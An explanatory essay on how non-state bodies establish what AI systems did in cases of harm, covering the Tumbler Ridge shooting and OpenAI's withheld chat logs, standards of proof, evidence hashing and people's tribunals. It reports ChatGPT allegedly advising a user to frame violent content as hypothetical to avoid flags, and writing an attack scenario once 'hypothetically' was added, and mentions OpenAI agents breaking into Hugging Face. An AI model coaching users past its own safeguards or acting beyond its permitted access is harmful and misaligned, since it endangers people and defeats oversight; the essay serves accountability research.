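# Non-State Fact-Finding About What AI Systems Did

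## Who investigates AI harms when regulators cannot see the records

Non-state fact-finding about AI means establishing what an AI system did, in a case of alleged harm or near harm, without legal power to compel evidence. People's tribunals, independent investigators, groups of newsrooms and public incident databases all do some of this work. The company that runs a system usually holds the records of what the system did, and public authorities often cannot see them, or can only after a long court fight.

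The dispute over the Tumbler Ridge shooting is a recent example. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in a small town in northern British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed afterwards that it had banned her account in June 2025 and that she had opened a second one. Mother Jones (2026) reported in April that OpenAI staff had debated telling the police about the first account. Company leaders decided that the account did not meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm.

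OpenAI refused the provincial government's request for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), which covered the province's September 21 announcement that it was suing. Three days later, Mother Jones published the first public account of the conversations, although its reporter had no power to demand the records. Ten weeks after that, on December 3, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the logs released on December 8, except for exchanges about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

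### Four claims in one dispute

Disputes about harm from an AI system usually involve four questions that each need separate proof: what the system output or did, why it did so, whether this caused the harm, and who is responsible.

Mark Follman, a Mother Jones reporter, wrote that ChatGPT explained to Van Rootselaar why OpenAI had flagged the first account, and advised presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical. He also reported that it declined to write a scenario about an attack on a college campus, then wrote it once the prompt included the word "hypothetically". A complete and authentic copy of the conversations would settle whether this happened. Follman told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, that he had reviewed "significant portions" of them. He did not disclose his sources, as The Canadian Press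 noted in *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), so readers could not check how he got the text or what the other portions contained. His reporting of the chatbot's refusals counts in his favour, because a reporter intent on the worst reading could have left them out.

Partial records can also mislead. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that the public chats contain no specific discussion of either killing. The mother's estate alleges that OpenAI declined to hand over the full history. An outsider cannot tell whether the killings were never discussed or were discussed in chats that only OpenAI holds.

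It is harder to establish why a system produced an output, and even a perfect copy of the chat may not show the reason. In the campus exchange, the system refused, the user added one word, and the system complied. The cause could lie in the model's training, in hidden instructions from the company, or in a filter that failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system details and information about tools as the material an analyst needs, and gives the example of a fault that starts with the instructions to the human raters whose feedback shapes a model. Nothing of that kind would appear in a user's chat window. Follman also asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and got no answer. The company says it did not know of that account until after the shooting, but an automated system could have flagged it without anyone reading the flag.

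Showing that a chatbot caused harm requires much more evidence from outside the company than showing what it said. After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself, a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats showed it had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The two sides could agree on every line of the transcript and still disagree about what would have happened without the chatbot. Relevant evidence includes his medical history, the timing of events and the testimony of people who knew him.

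Two causal claims about the Tumbler Ridge attack are easy to confuse. One is that ChatGPT's replies contributed to the attack. The other, which the province makes in its lawsuit, is that one telephone call to the police could have prevented it. The second claim depends on how the police would have responded to the call, which chat logs don't record.

Determining who was responsible requires another set of documents. In complaints filed on September 2, people who were at the school alleged that OpenAI's public relations leadership had overruled its safety team's recommendation to call the police. One complaint attributes the decision to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, "on information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim that the party believes but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane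 had been involved. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports both the allegation and the denial. Internal messages and sworn testimony could resolve the dispute, but the shooter's conversations cannot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly apologized, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026), but his apology does not identify who made the decision. Even after the facts are established, someone still has to set a rule for what a company owes to people who never used its product.

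### What the records are, and why a rerun cannot replace them

A log is a record that a system automatically makes of its inputs, its outputs, the tools it used and the times as it runs. A transcript is the ordered record of one conversation, or of one run by an agent, which is a model that carries out a task by using tools such as a web browser. Users often have a copy of the transcript but rarely have the log behind it, which may also hold account details and safety check results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that a user who complains to OpenAI can attach a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the matching logs. People outside the company cannot use the ID to get those logs.

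Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. Companies often keep it from users or show only a summary. It can be valuable evidence, though it is more text from the model and not a direct reading of the computation that produced the answer. The model version, meaning the exact model and settings in use at a given time, can matter a great deal to a case. For example, the estate of Soelberg's mother alleges that OpenAI released a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 after cutting safety testing short.

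An investigator without the log may not be able to reproduce what happened by entering the same prompt again. Language models produce text piece by piece, and the software normally picks each piece partly at random, using probabilities the model assigns, so identical prompts can get different replies. If a system gives a dangerous reply to some prompt once in fifty tries on average, the chance that twenty reruns all produce harmless replies is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. Twenty harmless replies would therefore be weak evidence that the dangerous reply never occurred. Turning the randomness off, where a company allows it, does not fully solve the problem, because small numerical differences between runs can still change which piece is picked.

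The system may also have changed. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since it banned Van Rootselaar's first account, so testing ChatGPT today may not show how it behaved earlier. A reply can also depend on everything earlier in the conversation, uploaded images, details the system has stored about the user and instructions the user never sees. If adding one word could turn a refusal into a campus attack scenario, an investigator working from a paraphrase is not recreating the original exchange. The websites and files an agent acted on may have changed too.

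A successful rerun shows only that the system can produce the output now, under the investigator's conditions. Investigators need the log to establish whether it did so on the day in question.

### Why regulators often lack access

In many places, no law requires companies to report AI incidents. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) describes India as having no comprehensive AI law and no clear plan for one, and links voluntary reporting to under-reporting. Even where reporting frameworks exist, the first report may contain little about causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission first asks for a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report.

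Thresholds then exclude most cases. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. But the law focuses on catastrophic risks, which a California Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge fall well below that threshold. The narrowness is deliberate, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends it as a way to keep regulation tied to demonstrated risks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If that is right, the regulator itself relies partly on non-state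 fact-finding.

Companies treat the design of their models and safety systems as trade secrets, and may resist giving them to a regulator at all. The public may not see what the regulator does receive. Under SB 53, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and the state publishes only an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The usual argument for withholding conversations is privacy rather than trade secrecy. Privacy is a serious concern in general, since chat logs can be as intimate as medical notes. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and a US statute on stored communications when it asked Corley to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed. She found none of these sufficient. Neither the police nor the province had requested sealing, and the province opposed it.

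Skills are scarce too, though the evidence is thinner. Johnson's *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* reports that at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July 2026, Morocco's Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni said very few lawyers and sociologists could understand these systems, and that AI researchers themselves sometimes lacked the tools. The remark is an expert's impression, not a count of regulators' staff, but it suggests that an agency could obtain the logs and still struggle to read them.

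National borders also limit investigators. The B.C. government (2026) announced a coroner's inquest, a formal public inquiry under provincial statute, into the Tumbler Ridge deaths. The chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, said the inquest would consider how online platforms share information with the police, but that he could not compel OpenAI, an American firm, to take part. *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (Depner, 2026) reports that he expected most businesses to cooperate out of self-interest. Six months later the province was suing in San Francisco, while OpenAI argued that the victims' cases belonged in British Columbia, partly because many witnesses and records were there. Both positions had some merit, because the evidence about the shooter's life is largely in Canada and the evidence about the chatbot is largely in the United States.

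Courts can force companies to disclose many records that regulators cannot see. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, and refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). But a lawsuit needs a claimant with money and a legal theory, the evidence may stay under a protective order, and logs may be gone before anyone requests them. In July 2026, the news organisations in that case accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and asked the judge to punish it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

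### The bodies that try anyway

A people's tribunal is a court-like hearing organised by civil society groups, usually because the official courts are closed to the complainants or have failed them. The best-known model is the Russell Tribunal of 1966, which examined the American intervention in Vietnam. A tribunal hears witnesses and publishes a reasoned, non-binding verdict. It cannot summon a company's engineers or punish a witness who lies. It is best suited to hearing testimony about harm, and it depends on transcripts from witnesses to establish what an AI system did.

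Independent inquiries are usually carried out by small teams of specialists who produce a technical report. Some teams study a system from outside, while others work inside the company with its agreement, as the evaluation organisation METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Teams that are let in can get more access to the logs than any other non-state body, but they cannot force the company to hand over documents, and it may keep some control over what they publish.

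Groups of newsrooms pool reporters, leaked documents and data, and publish articles and sometimes the data itself. They can protect a source who would never testify in public, but they cannot force anyone to reply. Follman, working for a single magazine, spent months sending OpenAI detailed questions that it did not answer. A larger group would have no more legal power than he did.

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, collect reports of many events so that researchers can look for patterns. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) observes that both are voluntary and that they use different definitions and reporting mechanisms. Their totals are therefore not directly comparable. They mostly hold information that somebody has already made public, without the activity logs or system details that would identify a cause. An entry is good evidence that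 someone reported an event, but its account of what happened is only as reliable as the reports it draws on.

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can take custody of the wreckage and flight recorders and subpoena documents and testimony without the airline's consent. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published before SB 53 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on the transport example in recommending an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. If a company's account is incomplete, an accident investigator can order it to produce the rest, while a non-state tribunal or a newsroom can ask again, look for another source, or publish the fact that the company did not answer.

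## Fixing the question, the standard of proof and the rules of evidence

A group without the power to compel evidence can still decide what it will ask, what its terms mean and how sure it must be before it states something as fact. It should publish those decisions before it collects evidence. Otherwise it can fit the question to the evidence it finds, and readers cannot tell whether it did. Suppose an inquiry asks whether a chatbot contributed to a death, obtains half of the conversations, and reports that the chatbot "failed to discourage" the user. That finding may be true and important, but it may also be the only one those conversations could support.

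A group investigating the Tumbler Ridge attack could ask what ChatGPT replied to the shooter's two accounts between stated dates, whether OpenAI's systems flagged the second account, and who decided not to call the police. Those questions would make a better mandate than "Did ChatGPT cause the attack?", which no single body of evidence could answer. A group needs to define its terms before it reads its cases, because choosing a definition afterwards also means choosing how many cases it has. For example, if a caseworker approves a computer's recommendation after looking at it for four seconds, the group could reasonably count that as an automated decision or as a human one.

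The International Bar Association and Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Guidelines on International Human Rights Fact-Finding Visits and Reports*, usually called the Lund-London Guidelines, require non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to fix a mission's terms of reference before it starts. The terms must not reflect predetermined conclusions, but they should leave room for related matters that come up during the mission.

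The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* is a 2020 manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Investigators who follow it write down at the start what they know, what they are assuming and what they do not know, and they work with several hypotheses at once. They can also list in advance what evidence would count as exonerating. In the Tumbler Ridge case, that list would include ChatGPT's refusals.

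Publishing the mandate early can be risky. OHCHR warns that revealing an investigation's scope to its target can create new vulnerabilities, and a company that learns which conversations matter may prepare its story or let records expire. A group worried about this can lodge a dated copy of its mandate with a lawyer or a university and publish it later, which still proves that the question came first.

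### The ladder of standards

Lawyers commonly distinguish five standards of proof, here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Standard | Roughly what it requires | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | Reliable material, consistent with other verified facts, that tends to show something happened | UN inquiries on Darfur (2004), Timor-Leste (2006) and Guinea (2009), for individuals' involvement |
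| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable and consistent information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe it | UN commissions on Syria (2011–2014) and North Korea (2013); International Criminal Court judges issuing arrest warrants |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Civil courts in many countries; the UN commission on Libya (2011) |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | US courts in some civil cases, such as many fraud claims |
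| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal courts |

The UN examples come from OHCHR's 2015 guidance for commissions of inquiry. UN commissions do not apply the criminal standard because they do not have to establish guilt as a court does. Most have used one of the two lowest standards, and fewer have used the balance of probabilities. Aksenova and Bergsmo, two scholars of international criminal law, attribute the difference to purpose. A criminal trial is held to decide whether an individual is responsible for a crime, while other fact-finding missions pursue the goals set by their mandates.

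The name of a standard of proof is a poor guide to how sure fact-finders were. OHCHR classifies the 2010 UN mission on Israel's interception of an aid flotilla as using the balance of probabilities, but the mission's members wrote that they "felt sure of their conclusions", which is close to how English judges explain the criminal standard to juries. The 2009 mission on Gaza asked only whether it had enough credible and reliable information to make a finding. OHCHR advises commissions to name and explain their standard in the report.

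OHCHR also accepts that the standard of proof may depend on the information a commission can get, which is realistic for an AI inquiry but also risky. If a company withholds its logs, a group may never get past reasonable suspicion. It can fairly publish on that basis if its wording reflects that standard. Grounds to suspect that a system gave certain advice are enough to support a demand for the logs, but not to report the advice as fact. However, a group that lowers its standard after the company refuses makes the refusal count against the company, which may be hiding something or may simply be following its lawyers' advice. Comparisons between bodies need the same caution, because people's tribunals choose their own standards and the AI Incident Database accepts events on the basis of alleged harm.

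Whatever the standard of proof, OHCHR says investigators should aim to corroborate each piece of information with two further independent and reliable sources, though one may be enough if the first source is a reliable primary one. Independence is easy to misjudge with AI outputs, since ten posts of the same screenshot are only one source. If ten users each recorded a similar dangerous reply, that is good evidence that the system tended to produce such replies, but weaker evidence that it gave one to an eleventh user who kept no copy. OHCHR does accept a consistent pattern as corroboration where other sources are very hard to find, as can happen with torture. A group that relies on a pattern this way should tell its readers.

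### Preserving and authenticating digital records

The Berkeley Protocol deals with open source information, meaning anything a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes a chat that a user has posted publicly, but not a company's logs or a transcript that a witness hands over in private. Its rules on searching are therefore of limited use in many AI cases, but its rules on preservation work just as well for private files.

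For a web page to be used as evidence in court, OHCHR requires at least the address, the underlying code and a dated capture of the full page. It also recommends keeping embedded images and videos, metadata such as the upload time, any comments needed to understand the item, a hash, and details of who collected it, when and from which machine.

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in a transcript gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The investigator calculates and records the hash when collecting the file. Anyone who later receives a copy can repeat the calculation, and if the two hashes match, the file has not changed since collection.

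A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the recorded hash was calculated. If a witness edits a transcript on Monday and an investigator hashes it on Tuesday, the edited version will pass every later check. A dishonest investigator could also alter the file and replace the recorded hash, so it helps to give an outsider a copy of the hash on the day of collection.

The chain of custody is a dated record of everyone who held the item, each transfer, and each analysis. Under the Protocol, investigators leave the original untouched, work on separate copies and document every change. OHCHR repeats the usual advice of information technology specialists to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one in another place. It also recommends rechecking the hashes of random samples, because storage decays. Its guidance for commissions adds that investigators should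 track every redacted copy and link it to the original. This matters for chat logs, which are often full of private details. A group could then publish the redacted version and let a trusted outsider compare it with the original.

This is a lot of work for a small NGO or a newsroom, and OHCHR concedes that the requirements may be stricter than those of journalism. It is worth doing because other bodies may later use the evidence. The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar had to hand its material to a separate body with a mandate for judicial investigations, and The Gambia relied on the mission's reports when it sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. A group that needs only reasonable suspicion for its own report may hold the best surviving evidence for a later trial.

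Authentication means establishing that a record is what its supplier claims it is. The Protocol divides this work into checks on the source, the file and the content. For a photograph, investigators can match landmarks to a map and estimate the time of day from shadows. A pasted chatbot transcript has no such clues, and a screenshot of a chat is easy to fake because anyone can edit the page's text in their browser before taking it. An export that the account holder downloads from the service while an investigator watches is much better evidence.

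ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on electronic evidence, describes several ways to obtain records from providers, including account exports, the account holder's consent, and subpoenas, which the US Stored Communications Act restricts. A non-state group can use only the first two. It can also ask the company to preserve records, as OHCHR suggests for social media, but the request is unlikely to achieve much. In ComplexDiscovery's reading of The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, large-scale preservation orders have so far worked only against providers that are parties to a case.

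The Protocol treats AI mainly as something investigators might use, and OHCHR warns them about bias when they process data with deep learning. The Protocol's list of what to capture doesn't include the model version, the company's hidden instructions or the details a chatbot has stored about its user. The omission is understandable, because OHCHR deliberately avoided rules for particular platforms and tools. But an investigator who followed the list could preserve a chatbot's reply perfectly and still not know which model wrote it.

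The Protocol assumes that the material exists before the investigator finds it, but when investigators prompt a chatbot, they create the reply they collect. A hash can show that nobody has altered that reply since, but a rerun is still not a record of the original conversation. At a minimum, the group should keep every attempt, including those that produced harmless replies.

Specialist supplements can fill gaps like these. The Institute for International Criminal Investigations' *Release of the Open-Source Practitioner's Guide to the Murad Code* (2025) announced one, written with the same Berkeley centre, for digital information about conflict-related sexual violence. A supplement for AI records could start with the entries missing from the capture list.

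### Visits, interviews and the NGO report

The International Bar Association and Raoul Wallenberg Institute launched the Lund-London Guidelines in June 2009 out of concern that courts and tribunals frequently referred to NGO reports without any agreed international standards for them. The guidelines mostly cover how to conduct a mission: choosing unbiased people with relevant expertise, interviewing all sides, obtaining informed consent and keeping notes secure. Investigators should try to verify alleged facts with an independent third party, and note where they could not. The report should disclose who funded the mission, how the team worked, what obstructed it and which third-party evidence it did not verify. If a member dissents, the NGO should consider publishing the dissent.

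The guidelines are much weaker on the standard of proof. The team must reach its conclusions to its "reasonable satisfaction", which does not match any step on the ladder. One careful team could take this to mean slightly more likely than not, another could take it to mean almost certain, and both would comply. Identifying the standard is only "good practice". Even so, the preamble states that compliance indicates that readers can reasonably rely on a report's conclusions. This claim is too strong, because good procedure makes bias and carelessness less likely, but a well-run mission can still find too little evidence.

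The guidelines are written for investigations with a place to visit and people to interview. A delegation cannot walk through an AI system as it would a prison, and interviewing the people the system harmed will not reveal which filter failed. The guidelines cover abuses by non-state actors, but they provide for a government to receive notice of the mission and comment on the draft, so an NGO investigating an AI company has to adapt those steps itself.

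A delegation must stop using interpreters who are not independent and, where possible, find others. This rule also works well for investigations of AI systems. Often only the company's own engineers can explain what the fields in a log mean, which in effect makes them interpreters employed by the accused party. A group may have no alternative to relying on them, but it should name them in the report and have an outside specialist check whatever can be checked.

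### Separating cause from blame

Under international aviation standards, the sole objective of an aircraft accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate. Investigators identify causes and contributing factors, but neither term implies fault. A cause is an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident, and a contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe.

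Under this rule, an investigator looking at Tumbler Ridge could find that OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was a contributing factor if a lower threshold would have made the attack less likely. The courts would decide whether the threshold was negligent.

The main benefit of the rule is candour, because an engineer who expects a report to name a culprit has good reason to say little. The rule also widens the search, since an investigator who is not looking for a guilty person is more likely to ask about training data, staffing and the instructions given to human raters. The idea of a contributing factor also suits cases in which a chatbot was one of several influences.

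However, aviation investigators can offer witnesses formal protection as well as a promise not to blame them. The rules generally keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of other proceedings, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations. Investigators also do not publish the names of those involved. A non-state group usually cannot guarantee that a court will never demand its interview notes, so its promise not to blame anyone is less reassuring to a nervous engineer.

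The rule can have serious drawbacks. Bereaved families often want to know who made the decision, and a group that adopts the rule cannot tell them. A company can quote a report that assigns no blame as if it were an acquittal. A people's tribunal exists to reach a verdict, so it could hardly adopt the rule. The UN often asks its commissions to identify those responsible.

For a technical team studying why a system failed, the aviation rule seems right, because the team's evidence is about mechanisms and its access often depends on goodwill. A group with a mandate to hold someone accountable can still separate the question of cause from the question of responsibility. OHCHR distinguishes between analyzing what happened, whether it broke the law, and who was responsible. A report that separates these questions can state the cause with confidence even if its finding on responsibility is tentative.

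### An illustrative claim with five links

The following case is invented, to illustrate the arithmetic. A tenant loses her housing benefit after a city's software scores her claim as probable fraud, and her landlord evicts her. She says that an automated decision cost her her home. Her claim rests on five links:

1. The score report in her possession is authentic.
2. The software produced that score for her, and not for someone with a similar name.
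3. The score was wrong, because she was entitled to the benefit.
4. The city stopped her payments because of the score.
5. The missing payments led to the eviction.

If the links are independent, the probability that the whole claim is true is the product of their five probabilities. This is about 0.77 if each link has a probability of 0.95, and about 0.59 if each has a probability of 0.90.

Authorities have fixed a number for only one of the five standards, the balance of probabilities, which means more than 0.5. Both totals meet that standard and the two weaker ones. If clear and convincing evidence means about 0.75, the first total barely meets it and the second does not. Neither is close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, if that means about 0.95. For the whole claim to reach 0.95, the group would need about 0.99 on every link.

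A civil court usually asks whether each element of a claim is more likely than not, rather than multiplying the probabilities together. A claimant with five independent elements at 0.6 could therefore win, although the chance that all five are true is only about 0.08. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem, and some conclude that probability is the wrong model for legal proof. A fact-finding body does not have to settle that argument. But if it announces that an automated decision caused a woman to lose her home, readers will assume it is sure of the whole story, so the relevant figure is the probability that every part of the story is true.

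If the links depend on one another, the group should multiply the probability of the first link by the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the chain. If it doesn't know how the links are related, the probability that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90 for five links at 0.90, and from 0.75 to 0.95 for five at 0.95. At 0.50, the claim does not meet even the balance of probabilities.

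Dependence between links often raises the total while making the findings more likely to fail together. Suppose links 1, 2 and 4 all rest on one file from the city, which has a 0.90 chance of being genuine. All three links are true if the file is genuine and false if it is forged. With the other two links still independent at 0.90, the total rises from 0.59 to about 0.73, but the chance that all three links are false together rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. A single forgery would make all three findings false, yet a reader who sees each of them at 0.90 might think that they support one another. The same evidence can also strengthen one link and weaken another. A caseworker's detailed notes might confirm that the software flagged the tenant, but also suggest that the caseworker stopped the payments for another reason.

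A single overall grade doesn't show which link is weak. Five links at 0.90 give a total of about 0.59, and so do four links at 0.98 and one at 0.64, but the two cases call for different work. Suppose the weak link is the eviction, because the tenant was already behind on her rent. Then the group should talk to the landlord and stop working on the score report. If the landlord's records raised that link to 0.90, the total would rise to about 0.83.

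The group should therefore publish a grade for each link, the evidence behind it, and any evidence that several links share. In this version of the tenant's case, it might report clear and convincing evidence that the score was authentic and wrong, and find on the balance of probabilities that the lost payments led to the eviction. The city could then contest the eviction finding without casting doubt on the findings about the score, and if new rent records appeared, the group could revise one finding and keep the rest.

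## Holding a people's tribunal

A people's tribunal does most of its fact-finding in public, and the accused party almost never attends. Most tribunals have dealt with war and political repression. Their organisers have had nearly sixty years to work out how a panel without state backing can make its findings credible. Two recent hearings dealt with accusations against technology companies.

### The Russell Tribunal

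In 1966 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell set up a tribunal to judge American conduct in Vietnam by the principles the United States had applied to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. No permanent international criminal court existed then. Russell recruited 24 jurors of 18 nationalities, including writers, politicians and trade union leaders, according to the French historian interviewed in Justice Info's *Guillaume Mouralis*. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre was the tribunal's executive president.

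The tribunal sent five missions to Vietnam, made up of doctors, chemists, agronomists, historians and lawyers. They questioned people, took photographs and collected samples of bombs. The North Vietnamese authorities hosted them and chose what they saw, taking them to bombed dykes, schools and hospitals. The damage was real, but investigators who visit a ruined hospital can prove only that a bomb hit it. They can't tell from the visit what share of the bombs hit hospitals, or whether there had been an anti-aircraft gun next door.

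The jury held two public sessions in 1967. In Stockholm in May, it considered whether the United States had committed aggression and bombed purely civilian targets. In Roskilde, near Copenhagen, in November and December, it considered illegal weapons, the treatment of prisoners and civilians, and genocide. More than 100 witnesses and experts appeared. Eight were Vietnamese, among them Do Van Ngoc, a nine-year-old with napalm burns, and Ngo Thi Nga, a teacher injured by a cluster bomb. Three former American soldiers told the Roskilde session that torture of prisoners was widespread and summary executions were common.

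The organisers invited the US government to present evidence, but it did not, and nobody argued its case in the hearings. It responded outside the hearings with a counter-propaganda campaign that Mouralis says involved the State Department, the FBI, the CIA and military intelligence.

The jury found the United States guilty on every main question, including genocide. Nearly all its votes were unanimous, although the vote on Japan's complicity in the aggression was eight to three.

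The finding on cluster bombs has held up best. A cluster bomb opens in the air and scatters small bomblets over a wide area. Physical samples, an injured witness and a detailed technical report by the physicist Jean-Pierre Vigier all supported the finding. Mouralis credits the report with forcing the American authorities to acknowledge "limited" use. That admission did not settle how many of these weapons the United States had dropped, or whether they were illegal. No treaty specifically banned cluster bombs until 2008, so the tribunal had to rely on general rules about indiscriminate attacks and needless suffering. The United States has not joined the 2008 treaty.

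Files that the US government later declassified also partly support the soldiers' testimony. They show that Army investigators substantiated more than 300 abuses by American troops in Vietnam, including killings of civilians and torture of detainees. The files confirm that such abuses happened repeatedly, but not that they were as common as the soldiers said.

The genocide verdict is much weaker. It depended on what American leaders intended, and Sartre argued that in Vietnam "the intention emerges from the facts". Bomb fragments and burns are poor evidence of intent, because an army indifferent to civilian deaths can leave the same traces as one that wants to destroy a people. No court has endorsed the verdict, but Mouralis points out that courts hardly ever examined American crimes in Vietnam, so the lack of an endorsement doesn't refute it.

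### The charge of partiality

Critics called the tribunal biased from the start, with good reason. Russell wanted a record that would "arouse passionate resistance", according to Red Pepper, a left-wing British magazine sympathetic to people's tribunals. *The Enduring Reputation of the Bertrand Russell War Crimes Tribunal* recounts that Ho Chi Minh, the leader of North Vietnam, began working with Russell on the project in 1964. His government contributed a large sum towards its costs. Most of the jurors came from peace organisations. The tribunal examined only the conduct of the United States and its allies, so it never asked whether North Vietnam or the southern insurgents had tortured prisoners or killed civilians.

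Sartre defended the tribunal in his opening speech, parts of which appear in the Uyghur Tribunal's *Judgment* (2021). "We are powerless: that is the guarantee of our independence," he said. The jurors represented no government or party, so nobody could give them orders. Mouralis instead argues that the tribunal was open about its politics and still investigated seriously.

Sartre's answer is inadequate because a juror who takes orders from nobody may still have decided the case before hearing it, and a donation from one of the warring parties may still bias a powerless tribunal. Mouralis's defence is better, but it works only for some findings. A bomb fragment is the same whoever picks it up, and a hostile expert can examine it, whereas an inference about a government's intentions depends much more on who draws it.

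A tribunal with a one-sided mandate can still make true findings, but it cannot compare the side it examined with the side it did not. Similarly, a tribunal that examined a single AI company could establish what that company's chatbot told a user, but not that a rival's chatbot would have been safer.

### From the Permanent Peoples' Tribunal to the Uyghur Tribunal

Lelio Basso, an Italian socialist politician who had served on Russell's jury, convened a second Russell Tribunal, on repression in Latin America. It held three sessions between 1974 and 1976. *Wielding the Human Rights Weapon* (Tulli, 2021) describes it as a political gathering that denounced the abuses as products of American imperialism. Basso also planned a standing body that could organise tribunals anywhere. It opened in Bologna in 1979, after his death, as the Permanent Peoples' Tribunal, and has since held more than 50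 sessions.

Some of those sessions dealt with industrial disasters, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In such cases, as with AI, the operator usually holds the technical records. A permanent body has the advantage of a published statute that it did not write with one defendant in mind. Its law is less orthodox than an official court's, because it applies the right of peoples to self-determination alongside the established international crimes. Readers should therefore check which law it applied when it found a "violation".

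The Uyghur Tribunal was a one-off body that took a much stricter approach to proof. In June 2020 the president of the World Uyghur Congress, a campaigning organisation, asked Geoffrey Nice to investigate China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Nice, a British barrister, had led the prosecution of the former Serbian president Slobodan Milosevic. He and eight others, including doctors, academics and business people, served without pay. The organisers looked for members with no particular interest in the Uyghurs or China. The World Uyghur Congress provided the initial money for travel, venues and some staff, as the tribunal disclosed in a footnote on the second page of its judgment.

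The panel required proof beyond reasonable doubt, the highest of the usual standards. Two expert witnesses had argued that "clear and convincing" evidence was enough, because a state cannot be criminally guilty of genocide as a person can. The panel rejected the lower standard because it thought a people's tribunal was useful only if others could rely on its findings without arguing about them again.

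The tribunal collected hundreds of full witness statements and thousands of documents, but only a small percentage of the witnesses testified in person. Its lawyers selected them to be representative, but the panel acknowledged that the gravity of what had happened to them had sometimes influenced the choice. Testimony selected this way can prove that torture took place in detention centres, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many detainees were tortured.

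The panel relied more on other evidence to judge the scale of what had happened. Satellite images indicated that about 16,000 mosques, 65% of the region's total, had been damaged or destroyed. In 29 counties where most people belonged to indigenous minorities, the birth rate in 2019 or 2020 was 58.5% below its average for 2011 to 2015.

During the September 2021 hearings, an anonymous source sent the tribunal a set of leaked Chinese government papers. The panel gave them to Adrian Zenz, a researcher on Xinjiang, and then to two academic reviewers, and all three defended their analysis at an extra public hearing. The papers closely matched a set that The New York Times had obtained in 2019. The match is limited evidence of authenticity because two copies of one forgery would also match, so the experts' own checks matter more. The panel recorded that it had concluded before the papers arrived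 that China's leaders had authorised a central plan. That finding would lose some support if the papers turned out to be forged, but it would still stand.

China ignored the tribunal's invitations to take part, and the panel inferred nothing from this. It even set aside the evidence of two witnesses, though it did not disbelieve them, because Chinese state records might have prompted questions that nobody present could ask.

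It also declined to find several serious allegations proved.

| Allegation | What the panel accepted | Why it stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Detainees died from neglect, torture and sexual violence | No proof that anyone intended the deaths |
| Extermination | There were deaths in custody | No evidence of mass killing |
| Enslavement | Large numbers of people had to work in factories against their will | No evidence that anyone treated them as property, for example by trading them |
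| Killing detainees for their organs | A researcher had found grounds for suspicion | The researcher himself called it "work in progress" |
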